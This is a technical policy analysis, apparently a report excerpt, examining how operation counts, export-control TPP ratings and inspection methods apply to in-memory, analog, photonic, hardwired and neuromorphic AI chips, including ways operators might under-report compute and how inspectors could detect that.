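Here n and m are the bit lengths of the two inputs, and k is the bit length of the running total. With 8-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, a multiply-accumulate takes 8 × 8 + 32 = 96 steps. The chip can therefore perform 1.31 × 10^13 multiply-accumulates per second, or 26 trillion operations per second if the multiplication and addition are counted separately. Its TPP is 26 × 8, or about 210.

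Shorter numbers take fewer steps. The middle three rows of this table use GSI's published cases, and the last applies the same formula to one-bit weights:

| Inputs | Running total | Steps | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 bits | 32 bits | 96 | 26 | 210 |
| 8 and 4 bits | 12 bits | 44 | 57 | 460 |
| 8 and 2 bits | 10 bits | 26 | 97 | 770 |
| 4 and 2 bits | 6 bits | 14 | 180 | 720 |
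| 8 and 1 bits | 9 bits | 17 | 148 | 1,180 |

The rating varies almost sixfold because TPP uses the length of the longer input, while the chip's speed depends on the lengths of both. By this formula, the Gemini-II's TPP can't exceed about 1,260 in any number format, which is below the export threshold of 1,600. A chip with eight times as many processors would score about 1,680 with 8-bit inputs and 9,500 with one-bit weights. BIS would count the higher figure, but a datasheet might list only the lower one.

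Corsair has a similar problem. d-Matrix advertises 9,600 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which is four times the 8-bit speed instead of the usual double. The card's total TPP, which is split between two packages, therefore rises from 19,200 at 8 bits to 38,400 at 4 bits.

TPP at least specifies that the operation is a multiply-accumulate, but GSI advertised its chip in other units. When GSI Technology (2023) announced that the design was ready for manufacture, it cited 184 trillion 8-bit additions per second and more than 5,800 trillion Boolean operations per second (logical steps such as AND and OR), at a faster clock speed of 1.4 gigahertz. At that speed, the chip could perform only about 31 trillion operations per second when doing 8-bit multiply-accumulates with a 32-bit total.

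The definition could also matter under California's and New York's laws, which leave "operation" undefined. Suppose a developer ran the earlier example, with 3.6 × 10^25 model operations, entirely on this kind of chip in 8-bit integers. Counting each one-bit addition separately would give 1.7 × 10^27 operations, 17 times the threshold.

The same question applies to UPMEM's processors because they have no floating-point circuits and need more than a hundred integer instructions to do one 32-bit floating-point multiplication. A regulator could avoid both problems by counting the multiply-accumulates in the model's mathematics, regardless of how many steps the chip takes to perform them.

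Number formats would also complicate data-centre inspections. If a Gemini-II's declared 8-bit work left an hour free, the chip could perform seven times as many operations in that hour with 4-bit and 2-bit inputs as with 8-bit inputs. The equivalent factor for 16-bit work on an Nvidia A100 was only 2.

### Does NorthPole escape operation counts?

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that compute thresholds don't work for brain-inspired hardware, and NorthPole is one of their main examples. They suggest that NorthPole performs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for comparable accuracy, reasoning that it is event-driven and its operations don't correspond neatly to FLOP. They don't show how they got that figure.

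Operations on IBM's NorthPole chip are easy to count. IBM's paper *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports that the multiplier in each core performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit integers, 4,096 on 4-bit integers and 8,192 on 2-bit integers. The brain inspired IBM to place memory beside computation, but the multipliers do ordinary matrix arithmetic and do not use spikes.

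The evidence that Kashif and colleagues cite comes from the same IBM paper. Appuswamy and colleagues shortened an IBM code-writing model to 3 billion parameters and ran it on 16 NorthPole cards and on several GPUs. Each user's request had 1,024 tokens, and the model generated another 1,024 in reply. The headline comparison, in the first two columns of figures below, is with an H100 handling one request at a time:

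| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100, one request | One H100, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
| Numbers flowing through the network | Mostly 4-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Requests at once | 28 | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens generated per second | 28,356 | 406 | 3,347 |
| Time per token for each user | 0.99 ms | 2.46 ms | 4.78 ms |
| Power | 672 W | 700 W | 700 W |
| Energy per generated token | 0.024 J | 1.7 J | 0.21 J |
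| Model operations per token | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^9 |

NorthPole generated 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 serving one user, and its users waited less than half as long for each token. But the conditions were unequal. NorthPole had 16 cards and served 28 users at once. The H100 also used higher-precision numbers, because IBM knew of no GPU software that could match NorthPole's lower precision.

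When the H100 handled 16 requests at once, NorthPole's energy advantage fell to about 9 times, but the H100's users waited nearly five times as long for each token as NorthPole's. NorthPole's energy advantage over Nvidia's low-power L4 was 2.2 times when the L4 handled 64 requests at once, but the L4's users waited 47 times as long as NorthPole's. IBM measured the power of the NorthPole cards but assumed that each GPU drew the same power however many requests it handled, which IBM acknowledges may understate the GPUs' efficiency.

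Both chips performed the same number of model operations. At two operations per weight, a model with 3 billion weights requires about 6 × 10^9 operations per token, or about 1.2 × 10^13 for a request and reply totalling 2,048 tokens. NorthPole used far less energy, mainly because it didn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory.

The difference in precision can't explain a hundredfold reduction either. TPP multiplies each operation by its bit length, so a 4-bit operation on NorthPole counts for a quarter as much as a 16-bit operation on the H100. Kashif and colleagues also say that the GPUs used 16-bit weights, but IBM reports 4-bit weights on every chip.

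They are right that a FLOP count doesn't reflect NorthPole's efficiency. But a threshold for training compute is meant to measure how much computation went into a model, regardless of how much electricity it took. The experiment also tested only inference, so NorthPole's efficiency didn't change the amount of compute used in training. IBM had already trained the model in 16-bit arithmetic on a trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, then on another 8.5 billion to recover the accuracy lost by shortening the numbers.

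A power meter would be much more misleading. An inspector who applied the H100's single-request figure for operations per joule to NorthPole's electricity use would underestimate NorthPole's work by a factor of 73.

Measuring the traffic between cards would work better. Each of the model's 14 main layers has about 220 million weights, or 110 megabytes at 4 bits each, which stay on one card. For each token, the card passes on only 4,096 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at 4 bits each. Inspectors could count the tokens from this traffic and multiply by the operations per token. They would also need a record of the model from when the server loaded it onto the cards.

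*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the design scaled up to a rack of 288 cards that uses 30 kilowatts. The rack can serve three copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, or one copy of a model with 70 billion. Its peak is 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, equal to about 30 H100s. A treaty that measured clusters only by 16-bit performance would count NorthPole's smaller 16-bit units but not its main multipliers, so the rack could fall below a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

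NorthPole is still a research prototype, though Modha, who leads the project at IBM, reported in June 2026 that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested it in flight.

### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits during manufacture, which goes further than keeping them in the chip's memory. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas reduced the model's weights to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, as Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*.

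In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) adds that AMD plans to use the chips alongside its GPUs, and that Taalas's second chip is meant for models with about 20 billion parameters. Each new model needs a new chip, but Taalas says that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and that preparing a new design for manufacture takes about two months.

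Inference on such a chip is unusually easy to count. The number of weights never changes, so an inspector needs only the number of tokens:

operations = 2 × 8 × 10^9 × tokens processed

At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 performs the equivalent of about 270 trillion operations per second. A counter for tokens could be much simpler than one for operations. Inspectors could check which model a chip contains by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. Longer inputs would add some work that this conversion from tokens to operations leaves out.

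An export rating is harder to calculate because the weights are part of the wiring and vary in bit length. At the single-user speed of 17,000 tokens per second, the TPP would be about 2,200 if the numbers flowing through the network have 8 bits and 4,400 if they have 16. Given the chip's area of about 815 mm², export controls would not cover it at 8 bits but would at 16. The chip's peak rate may be higher than its single-user speed, which would raise both TPP figures.

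The HC1 can't train a new version of its built-in model, because its main weights are fixed. However, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), the chip supports low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. A developer could train the adapters on GPUs and load them onto the chip.

A chip that can't change its main weights can still contribute to training another model. About 1,200 HC1s could perform 10^25 operations in a year of generating text. If a developer trained a new model on that text, the EU would count those operations towards the new model's total. The chips could also generate answers for reinforcement learning, and the developer could load updated adapters between rounds. Inspectors could rule out conventional training on these chips, but they would still have to count the tokens the chips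 generated and find out how the operator used them.

### Chips that can only run models

A more flexible option would be a chip that can run many models but can't practically train one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such inference-only chips for treaties that restrict large training runs but allow people to use existing models.

Inference-only chips could greatly reduce the computing capacity that inspectors have to check for secret training. The earlier data centre, with 10,000 H100-like chips running at their full peak rate for 720 hours, could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If 6,000 of those chips were inference-only, inspectors would need to account for training on only the other 4,000, which could perform at most about 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

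Inference-only chips are hard to design. Many current chips work better for inference than for training, but a treaty would need chips that remain impractical for training even after a government has spent years looking for a way around the restriction. Scher and Thiergart warn that designing them may be "effectively impossible", partly because developers could invent new training methods to suit the restricted chips. They expect development and testing to take at least two years, followed by more time for mass production.

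One way to restrict a chip would be to leave out the operations needed for the backward pass, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a skilled operator might approximate those operations or send them to other chips. In ordinary training, the forward pass accounts for a third of the model operations, so an operator might run that third on the restricted chips and the rest on GPUs. Training methods that test many slightly altered copies of a model need only forward passes, so a restricted chip could do nearly all of the work if its operator could load new weights quickly.

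The restriction would be more useful in domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than governments, mostly follow the law and may have employees willing to report violations. A regulator could exempt these chips from some checks on training but require signed token counts, so that the total still includes synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

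## Analog accelerators

An analog accelerator does some of its arithmetic without digital logic, but inspectors can still count its multiply-accumulates fairly easily, because the size of each array determines how many that array can perform in one step. Giving the chip an export rating or checking its work by rerunning it is harder, because its results contain noise and its stored weights may drift.

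Few companies sell these chips. Reuther and colleagues list more than 100 commercial AI accelerators and class only five as analog, from the American companies Mythic, Aspinity and AIStorm.

### From voltages to digital numbers

The usual design is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. A matrix multiplication takes four steps:

1. The operator programs each cell with a conductance (a measure of how easily current flows through it). A larger weight gets a higher conductance.
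2. Converters turn the input numbers into voltages, one for each input wire.
3. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the cells on an output wire add together on that wire.
4. A second set of converters measures the total current on each output wire and turns it into a digital number.

Suppose two cells with conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens share an output wire, and their inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. Their currents are 2 and 10 microamps, so the converter measures 12 microamps. The cells and wire have done two multiplications and an addition without logic circuits.

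*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES chip, which has 64 such arrays, each with 256 inputs and 256 outputs. Its cells contain a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and heating pulses can set its conductance anywhere in between. Conductance can't be negative, so each weight uses four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones. The chip represents larger inputs with longer pulses of the same voltage. Digital circuits beside each array correct the results and combine them with those of neighbouring arrays.

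Mythic uses flash memory, in which trapped charge controls how well a transistor conducts. EnCharge AI, a startup that grew out of Princeton University research, adds up charges instead of currents. *A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory Computing* (Jia, Ozatay and colleagues, 2021) describes a Princeton prototype. Each cell stores one bit of a weight in SRAM, and a logic gate multiplies it digitally by one bit of the input. The result goes to a tiny capacitor, and all the capacitors on a wire share their charge to produce an analog sum.

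### Counting one step of the array

A 256 × 256 array combines 256 inputs with 65,536 weights in one step, performing one multiply-accumulate per weight. By convention, each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so a step counts as 131,072 operations even though a crossbar has no digital multiplier. The 64 arrays on IBM's chip together perform about 8.4 million operations per step. At the chip's peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second, a step takes about 133 nanoseconds.

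IBM ran its experiments in a slower, more accurate mode with a peak of 16.1 trillion operations per second. In this mode, the chip handles each combination of positive and negative inputs and weights separately, so one matrix multiplication takes four readings of the array. A meter that counted every reading as a complete multiplication would record four times the actual number of operations.

The converters on the output wires are a natural place for a meter, because each conversion is a digital event:

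operations = 2 × conversions × inputs per output wire

For one full step of a 256 × 256 array, that gives 2 × 256 × 256 = 131,072 operations. The Princeton design needs a further correction because it handles numbers bit by bit. Each conversion sums 1,152 one-bit products, so the number of complete multiply-accumulates per conversion is 1,152 divided by the product of the weight and input bit lengths. That is 72 with 4-bit weights and inputs and 18 with 8-bit ones, so the meter would also have to record the number format.

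The formula also assumes that the whole array is in use. Suppose a layer has 200 inputs and 100 outputs, so it occupies 20,000 of the 65,536 cells. It needs 40,000 operations, but the formula would count 131,072. The image-recognition network that IBM ran on its chip filled only about 45% of the cells, while its image-captioning network filled 97%. Digital chips have the same problem. Verhelst and colleagues note that Google reduced the grids in its TPUs from 256 × 256 to 128 × 128 so that fewer circuits would sit unused.

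An operator could use the empty part of an array for secret work. In the example, a second layer with 56 inputs and 156 outputs would fit in the unused rows and columns. If the remaining cells held zeros, the two layers wouldn't interfere, and the array could compute both in the same step. The secret layer would add 17,472 operations, but the simple meter would still show 131,072.

A better meter would count only the inputs that carry data and the outputs the chip uses. Its count would rise from 40,000 to 131,072 when the operator added the second layer. The count would overstate the secret work, but inspectors would know that something had changed.

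The arrays don't do all of a language model's arithmetic. Digital circuits do the comparisons between tokens, because these use numbers that the model produces as it runs instead of fixed weights that the arrays could store (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). Inspectors would have to add the digital operations to the analog count.

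### Noise, drift and calibration

Not all the digits in an analog array's output are meaningful, so engineers estimate its effective precision, the number of bits at which a digital chip would make errors of about the same size. IBM's chip takes 8-bit inputs and its converters produce 12-bit results, but Le Gallo and colleagues found that it was only as accurate as a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

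The errors have several causes. A heating pulse doesn't set a conductance exactly, so IBM's chip repeatedly adjusts and measures each cell. With its more accurate programming method, the chip stops when the conductance is within about 3% of the full range, or after 30 attempts. Random fluctuations add noise every time the chip reads a cell. The converters also round their results and cut off values outside their range.

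*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia et al., 2026) describes a new IBM memory cell that reduces some of these errors. The measured effective precision was more than 5 bits, compared with the 3 to 4 bits the paper gives as typical of the best current systems. The test array was only 10 × 8, so the result may not hold for a full-size chip.

In phase-change memory, conductance also falls after programming, following the formula

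G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

G is the conductance, t is the time since programming, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and ν is the drift rate. One version of the new IBM cells had a median ν of 0.006. At that rate, a cell would lose about 6% of its conductance between one minute and 30 days after programming. With a ν of 0.06, it would lose 47%.

The cells drift at different rates, so the chip can only partly correct for drift by multiplying all its results by one number. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* reports that an IBM chip lost about 5% of its accuracy to drift over 30 days, and that recalibration reduced the loss to less than 1%.

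Calibration also means choosing how to map weights to conductances and what range of currents the converters should cover. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, its average score on a set of tests had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%. Much of the drop came from a few large values, which forced the converters to cover a wide range in coarse steps. They raised the score to 72.2% without retraining by mixing the weights mathematically before programming them and reversing the mixing digitally afterwards.

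### Which bit length?

Because a voltage has no bit length, IBM's chip could have any of these TPP ratings, assuming that analog operations count at all under a rule written for "digital processing units":

| Choice of bit length | Bits | TPP at peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the converters | 12 | 757 |
| Digital inputs | 8 | 505 |
| Effective precision of the weights, high estimate | 4 | 252 |
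| Effective precision of the weights, low estimate | 3 | 189 |

The rule refers to inputs, which favours using 8 bits. All four ratings are far below the lowest export threshold of 1,600, so the choice has no legal effect for this chip.

The number format could matter for EnCharge's EN100. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, reports a peak of just over 200 trillion operations per second and notes that EnCharge has not published the number format. The TPP would be just over 1,600 at 8 bits and about 800 at 4 bits. The EN100 is probably exempt either way, because EnCharge sells it for laptops and other small devices rather than data centres. A data-centre version with a die smaller than about 500 mm² would fall under the controls at 8 bits but not at 4.

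Effective precision would make a poor legal unit because it depends on how the owner programs the chip and falls as the cells drift. IBM improved it without changing the hardware, by using up to two cells for each weight's value instead of one. A fixed 8 bits, which BIS used for analog chips in 2022, is cruder but gives a chip the same rating throughout its life.

### Running analog work again

Noise affects re-execution even on the same chip, and a second chip will also have different programming errors. *Analog-memory-based 14nm Hardware Accelerator for Dense Deep Neural Networks including Transformers* acknowledges that digital computing is much better for work that needs "true reproducibility".

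The differences are also much larger than the few millionths that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs. On IBM's chip, a single weight can be off by about 3% of the full range. In the image-captioning test, some of the chip's captions differed from those the same network produced in software, although the average scores were almost identical.

Exact fingerprints of the weights would probably fail too, because a digital fingerprint changes completely if a single bit changes. Suppose inspectors read the 7.1 million analog weights of the ALBERT model twice, and each weight had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a different number the second time. The two fingerprints would match less than once in a thousand attempts.

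EnCharge's approach avoids this problem if its product stores weights in SRAM, as the Princeton prototype does, because SRAM holds exact bits that inspectors can copy and fingerprint. The results would still vary a little. The prototype's noise averaged 0.68 of the converter's smallest step, enough to change the last digit of many readings, but the prototype classified 91.51% of images correctly in one test, compared with 91.68% for an exact simulation.

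For other analog chips, inspectors could fingerprint the digital file that the operator used to program the weights. Developers normally train these models on digital hardware, so such a file should exist. The inspectors would also have to check that the chip held those weights. If the operator had mixed the weights before programming them, as Karfakis and Gupta suggest, the inspectors would need a record of how they were mixed.

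IBM's researchers have used a method that could help with this check. They sent 2,048 random inputs through each array, measured the outputs, and calculated the weights that best explained them. When each weight used one cell for its value, most of the chip's error came from weights that differed from their targets. Inspectors could measure a chip's actual weights this way and use them to predict its results more closely than the original file would allow. They would have to repeat the measurements as the cells drifted.

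This method could reveal changes that are too small to see in any one weight. Suppose an array has N weights, the inspectors' measurements have a typical random error of σ, and the operator has changed every weight by a small amount δ in a known pattern. The strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, is roughly

(δ ÷ σ) × √N

With 65,536 weights, even a change one-hundredth the size of the error would produce a signal of about 2.6 standard deviations, which would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But inspectors would have to know what pattern to look for, so they could test for a particular forbidden model much more easily than they could detect an unknown small modification.

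The other option is to allow a statistical tolerance. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models the errors in a Chinese analog system that stores weights in flash memory. The model's predicted error distribution closely matched the measurements, while an uncalibrated bell curve fitted much worse. Inspectors could use such a model to decide whether analog error could plausibly explain a difference.

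But the allowance might have to be very large. In hybrid tests with errors of about 15% of each weight's value, Feng and colleagues found that the language model Llama 3 8B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Inspectors who checked only the quality of the answers might not notice that an operator had substituted a smaller model. Comparing results layer by layer would work better, because it would catch errors before they could build up.

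Feng and colleagues, IBM and the Princeton team tested their hardware's accuracy, and none of them had to detect an operator trying to cheat. A test of detection would run an approved model and several slightly altered versions on different chips over several months, and measure how often inspectors could tell the approved model from the altered ones.

### What analog chips have run

The largest network that Le Gallo and colleagues ran on the HERMES chip had 4.1 million weights. The ALBERT language model had 7.1 million on a single chip, and its average score was 1.8% below the digital version's. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a larger IBM test, with 45 million weights spread across five chips. Those chips had no digital processors, so other hardware did the remaining calculations.

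Commercial chips are also still small. Mythic's M1076 can store up to 80 million weights, according to Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022). TetraMem has finished designing a resistive-memory chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights and has sent it for manufacture, according to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026). Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* announces Vanguard, a chip for language models that is planned for 2027 and will combine an analog die with a digital one.

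EnCharge gives each EN100 chip 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so it could run much larger models by loading weights into its arrays as needed. Peddie calculates that the memory's speed would limit a 7-billion-parameter model to about 10 tokens per second. That is about 0.14 trillion operations per second, or less than 0.1% of the chip's peak. Multiplying running time by peak rate would greatly overstate the work done in such a job, but inspectors could estimate the work from the memory traffic. As of November 2026, EnCharge had published no shipment figures and no performance tests for language models.

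Feng and colleagues report the largest models, at 8 billion parameters, on a cluster of 16 chips. In this hybrid test, the analog chips handled the multiplications by fixed weights and digital hardware did the rest. They caution that their deployment diagram is not evidence that the dies ran the whole model. To hold all the weights at once, each chip would have to store more than 400 million, over five times the capacity of Mythic's M1076.

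The Chinese cluster performed better with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so an early error is less likely to spoil everything that follows. At the same noise level, LLaDA's maths score fell from 70.2% to 62.8%, a much smaller drop than Llama's. Noise lowered its score by 40.4% relative to its digital score with 64 rounds, but by only 3.9% with 512. Eight times as many rounds requires roughly eight times as many operations, so inspectors would need to know the number of rounds as well as the length of the answer.

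The design of the Chinese chips also complicates export controls. Each chip combines a 28-nanometre flash die, which does the analog arithmetic, with a 12-nanometre logic die. If the older die uses planar transistors, the controls exclude its area when calculating performance density, which makes the chip's density higher.

Researchers in China are also building Transformers from resistive memory. *Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports performance close to that of a GPU workstation, with 1.7% of the energy use, in tests on tracking objects in video and answering questions about images.

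None of these systems trained a large network in its analog arrays. IBM trained its networks in software, adding artificial noise so that they would tolerate the chip's errors. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard language models perform worse on analog hardware than they would with 4-bit digital weights, so training with noise can be necessary. Retraining a model this way adds to its total training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model retrained on 10 billion tokens would require about 4.8 × 10^20 additional operations.

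Training on analog chips is difficult because the weights have to change at every step. Syed and colleagues' new cells survived a million strong heating pulses. Spread over a run of 140,000 steps, as in the earlier Jais 2 example, that is only about seven pulses per cell per step. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) avoids some of this wear by keeping the main weights fixed and training only small adapters. It also accumulates small changes before writing them to the cells. Its experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters.

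Inspectors could take advantage of this difficulty by counting writes as well as conversions. In a chip that keeps a whole model in its arrays, inference needs almost no writes after the operator loads the weights, while ordinary training would need a great many. A write counter wouldn't work as well for chips like the EN100 if they keep loading weights from external memory during inference.

### Energy, including the rest of the chip

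Analog companies often advertise the efficiency of the array alone, leaving out the memory and digital circuits around it. This table compares peak figures, which come from published specifications and measurements:

| Chip | Number format | What the figure covers | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton prototype | 4-bit | Analog array | 121 |
| Princeton prototype | 4-bit | Array, input buffers and nearby digital circuits | 72 |
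| EnCharge EN100 | Not stated | Whole card | 24 |
| IBM HERMES, fast mode | 8-bit inputs and outputs | Matrix multiplication | 9.8 |
| IBM HERMES, accurate mode | 8-bit inputs and outputs | Matrix multiplication | 2.5 |
| Mythic M1 | Not stated | Whole chip | 6–8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | Whole GPU | 2.8 |

In its accurate mode, IBM's chip was no more efficient at peak than an H100, though it used an older manufacturing process. It was even less efficient on real work. Running one input through a deep layer of the image-recognition network took 1.51 microjoules, including the digital processing. If that layer was one of the network's three largest, the chip performed about 0.6 trillion operations per joule.

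Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* advertises 100 times the performance per watt of a GPU "at system level". The M1's specifications suggest two or three times the performance per watt of an H100 at peak. The advantage could be larger when a GPU spends most of its energy fetching weights, and Mythic may have been referring to a different GPU or a later chip.

IBM's chip draws about 6.5 watts in both its fast and slow modes but performs four times as many operations per second in the fast one, so power measurements couldn't distinguish the two modes.

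### Computing with light

Photonic chips are a second kind of analog accelerator. They represent numbers as properties of light, such as brightness. To multiply the numbers, the chips pass the light through materials or devices that change it. Detectors then turn the result into digital numbers.

*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how light helped train a language model with 1.07 billion parameters. Tiny mirrors imposed a pattern on a laser beam, a material scattered the light, and a camera recorded the result. This multiplied the input by a huge random matrix determined by the material's structure. The training method used these random products to send error signals directly to different parts of the network, replacing the usual step-by-step backward pass.

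The optical processor was rated at 1,500 trillion operations per second at under 30 watts, but training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary training on digital hardware. The processor could handle about a million inputs and two million outputs at once, whereas the language task typically used only about a thousand of each, or one two-millionth of the full matrix.

Nearly all the operations were still digital. Multiplying a thousand inputs by a matrix to get a thousand outputs takes about 2 million operations, while the usual formula gives about 6.4 billion per token for training the whole model. The optical part was therefore probably well under 0.1% of the total. An inspector could leave it out of the operation count, but would need the original device or a measured copy of its matrix to rerun the training, because another piece of scattering material would produce a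 different random matrix.

Larger photonic systems exist only as designs. In *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons*, Na, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose one that would run a model the size of GPT-3 at 12,600 trillion operations per second. They say it would need only a 40-nanometre production line. If its analog operations counted toward TPP, its TPP at 8 bits would be about 100,000, more than six times that of an Nvidia H200.

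Some photonic devices don't perform multiply-accumulates. Williams, Jin and Papp, in work listed by the US standards agency NIST, used the behaviour of light in a small resonator to carry out a language model's attention step, which decides how much weight to give each earlier token. The resonator has no grid of weights to count, so an inspector could only count the operations a digital chip would need for the same step. That number would depend on which digital method the inspector chose.

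## Neuromorphic chips

Most neuromorphic chips are digital, so they avoid the noise and drift of analog arrays, and an inspector could in principle count their operations exactly. But the count varies with the data, and reasonable ways of counting the same job can give totals that differ by a factor of 40.

### How spiking chips compute

In an ordinary neural network, every neuron produces a number each time the network runs. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential, and sends a spike only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the neuron loses a tenth of its potential at each time step. A spike arriving over a connection with a weight of 0.6 raises the potential from 0 to 0.6. By the next step the potential has leaked to 0.54. A second spike over the same connection raises it to 1.14, so the neuron fires and its potential drops back to 0.

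Engineers call each connection a synapse. A synaptic operation is the update that one spike causes at one synapse. In the simplest case, it adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's potential.

On Intel's Loihi 2, each neuron is a small program running on one of about 120 cores. The cores work independently within a time step, but all wait for the slowest to finish before starting the next (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). Intel put 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a research machine the size of a microwave oven, and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories (Intel, 2024).

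SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, relies more on software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes 152 small general-purpose processors that typically wake every millisecond. Each one adds the weights for incoming spikes, updates its neurons and sends out any new spikes. Each one also has an accelerator for ordinary matrix multiplication. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a full-scale machine with 5 million cores, which would take about 33,000 chips.

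China's Darwin Monkey contains 960 Darwin 3 chips from Zhejiang University. According to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), it can run a "brain-like" version of a DeepSeek language model. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that the computer's designers also want neuroscientists to use it to simulate brains.

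| | Hala Point | One SpiNNaker2 chip | Darwin Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,152 | 1 | 960 |
| Neurons | 1.15 billion | More than 150,000 | More than 2 billion |
| Synapses | 128 billion | Depends on the network | More than 100 billion |
| Power | At most 2,600 W | 0.08 to 2.2 W | About 2,000 W in typical use |

Neuron counts are a poor measure of speed, and the speed figures are hard to compare. Intel rates Hala Point at 20,000 trillion operations per second on conventional networks, but also at 380 trillion synapses per second. Even if each synapse counts as a multiplication and an addition, the second figure is 760 trillion operations per second, about 1/26 of the first.

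Intel measured efficiency on a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active, so the chips had to process only about 1% of the connections in a dense network. The 20,000 trillion figure probably includes all the operations they skipped.

Measured by 8-bit peak performance, Hala Point equals about 10 H100s using the higher figure and 0.4 using the lower one. Two of these machines would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents using the higher figure but fall far below it using the lower one.

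SpiNNaker2's two ratings differ more because they describe different circuits. Its matrix accelerators reached 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while its processors can handle about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second when simulating spiking neurons. An inspector who knew only the second rating could underestimate the chip's capacity by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Three counts for one layer

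Take a layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs. An ordinary pass through it takes a million multiply-accumulates, or 2 million operations. A spiking version might run for four time steps, with 5% of the inputs spiking at each step:

synaptic operations = time steps × share of inputs spiking × connections

4 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 200,000

A simulator that doesn't skip the gaps between spikes would process every connection at all four steps, which takes 8 million operations. The two counts differ by a factor of 40, although the network and its input are the same.

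Suppose a training run keeps these proportions throughout, and regulators accept whichever count the developer reports. The choice then determines which thresholds the run crosses:

| What the developer counts | One layer | Whole run | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | 200,000 | 5 × 10^24 | None |
| One ordinary dense pass | 2 million | 5 × 10^25 | EU |
| All four steps, counted densely | 8 million | 2 × 10^26 | EU, California and New York |

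The synaptic count excludes neuron updates. The 4,000 updates in this layer hardly matter beside its 200,000 synaptic operations, but updates could be a large part of the work in a network with few connections per neuron.

The synaptic count is also hard to predict. If 20% of the inputs spiked at each step instead of 5%, the count would rise to 800,000. A developer could measure the spiking rate in a small trial, but the rate may change as the network learns or when it receives different data.

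The number of synaptic operations also depends on how a chip represents numbers as spikes. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng et al., 2025) compares several methods. The simplest sends one spike for each unit, so the number 100 takes 100 spikes. Another sends the number's binary digits one after another, with a spike for each 1, so 100 (64 + 32 + 4) takes three spikes. Over the same connection, the first method requires 100 synaptic operations and the second requires three, although with the second the chip also has to scale the results by powers of two.

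For a spiking network converted from an ordinary one, a regulator could count a single dense pass, which doesn't depend on the spiking rate or the coding method. This count makes less sense for a network designed around spike timing, because each step may do work that has no equivalent in a dense pass. The developer of such a network should report the number of steps and the synaptic operations separately.

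### Do thresholds and audits fail?

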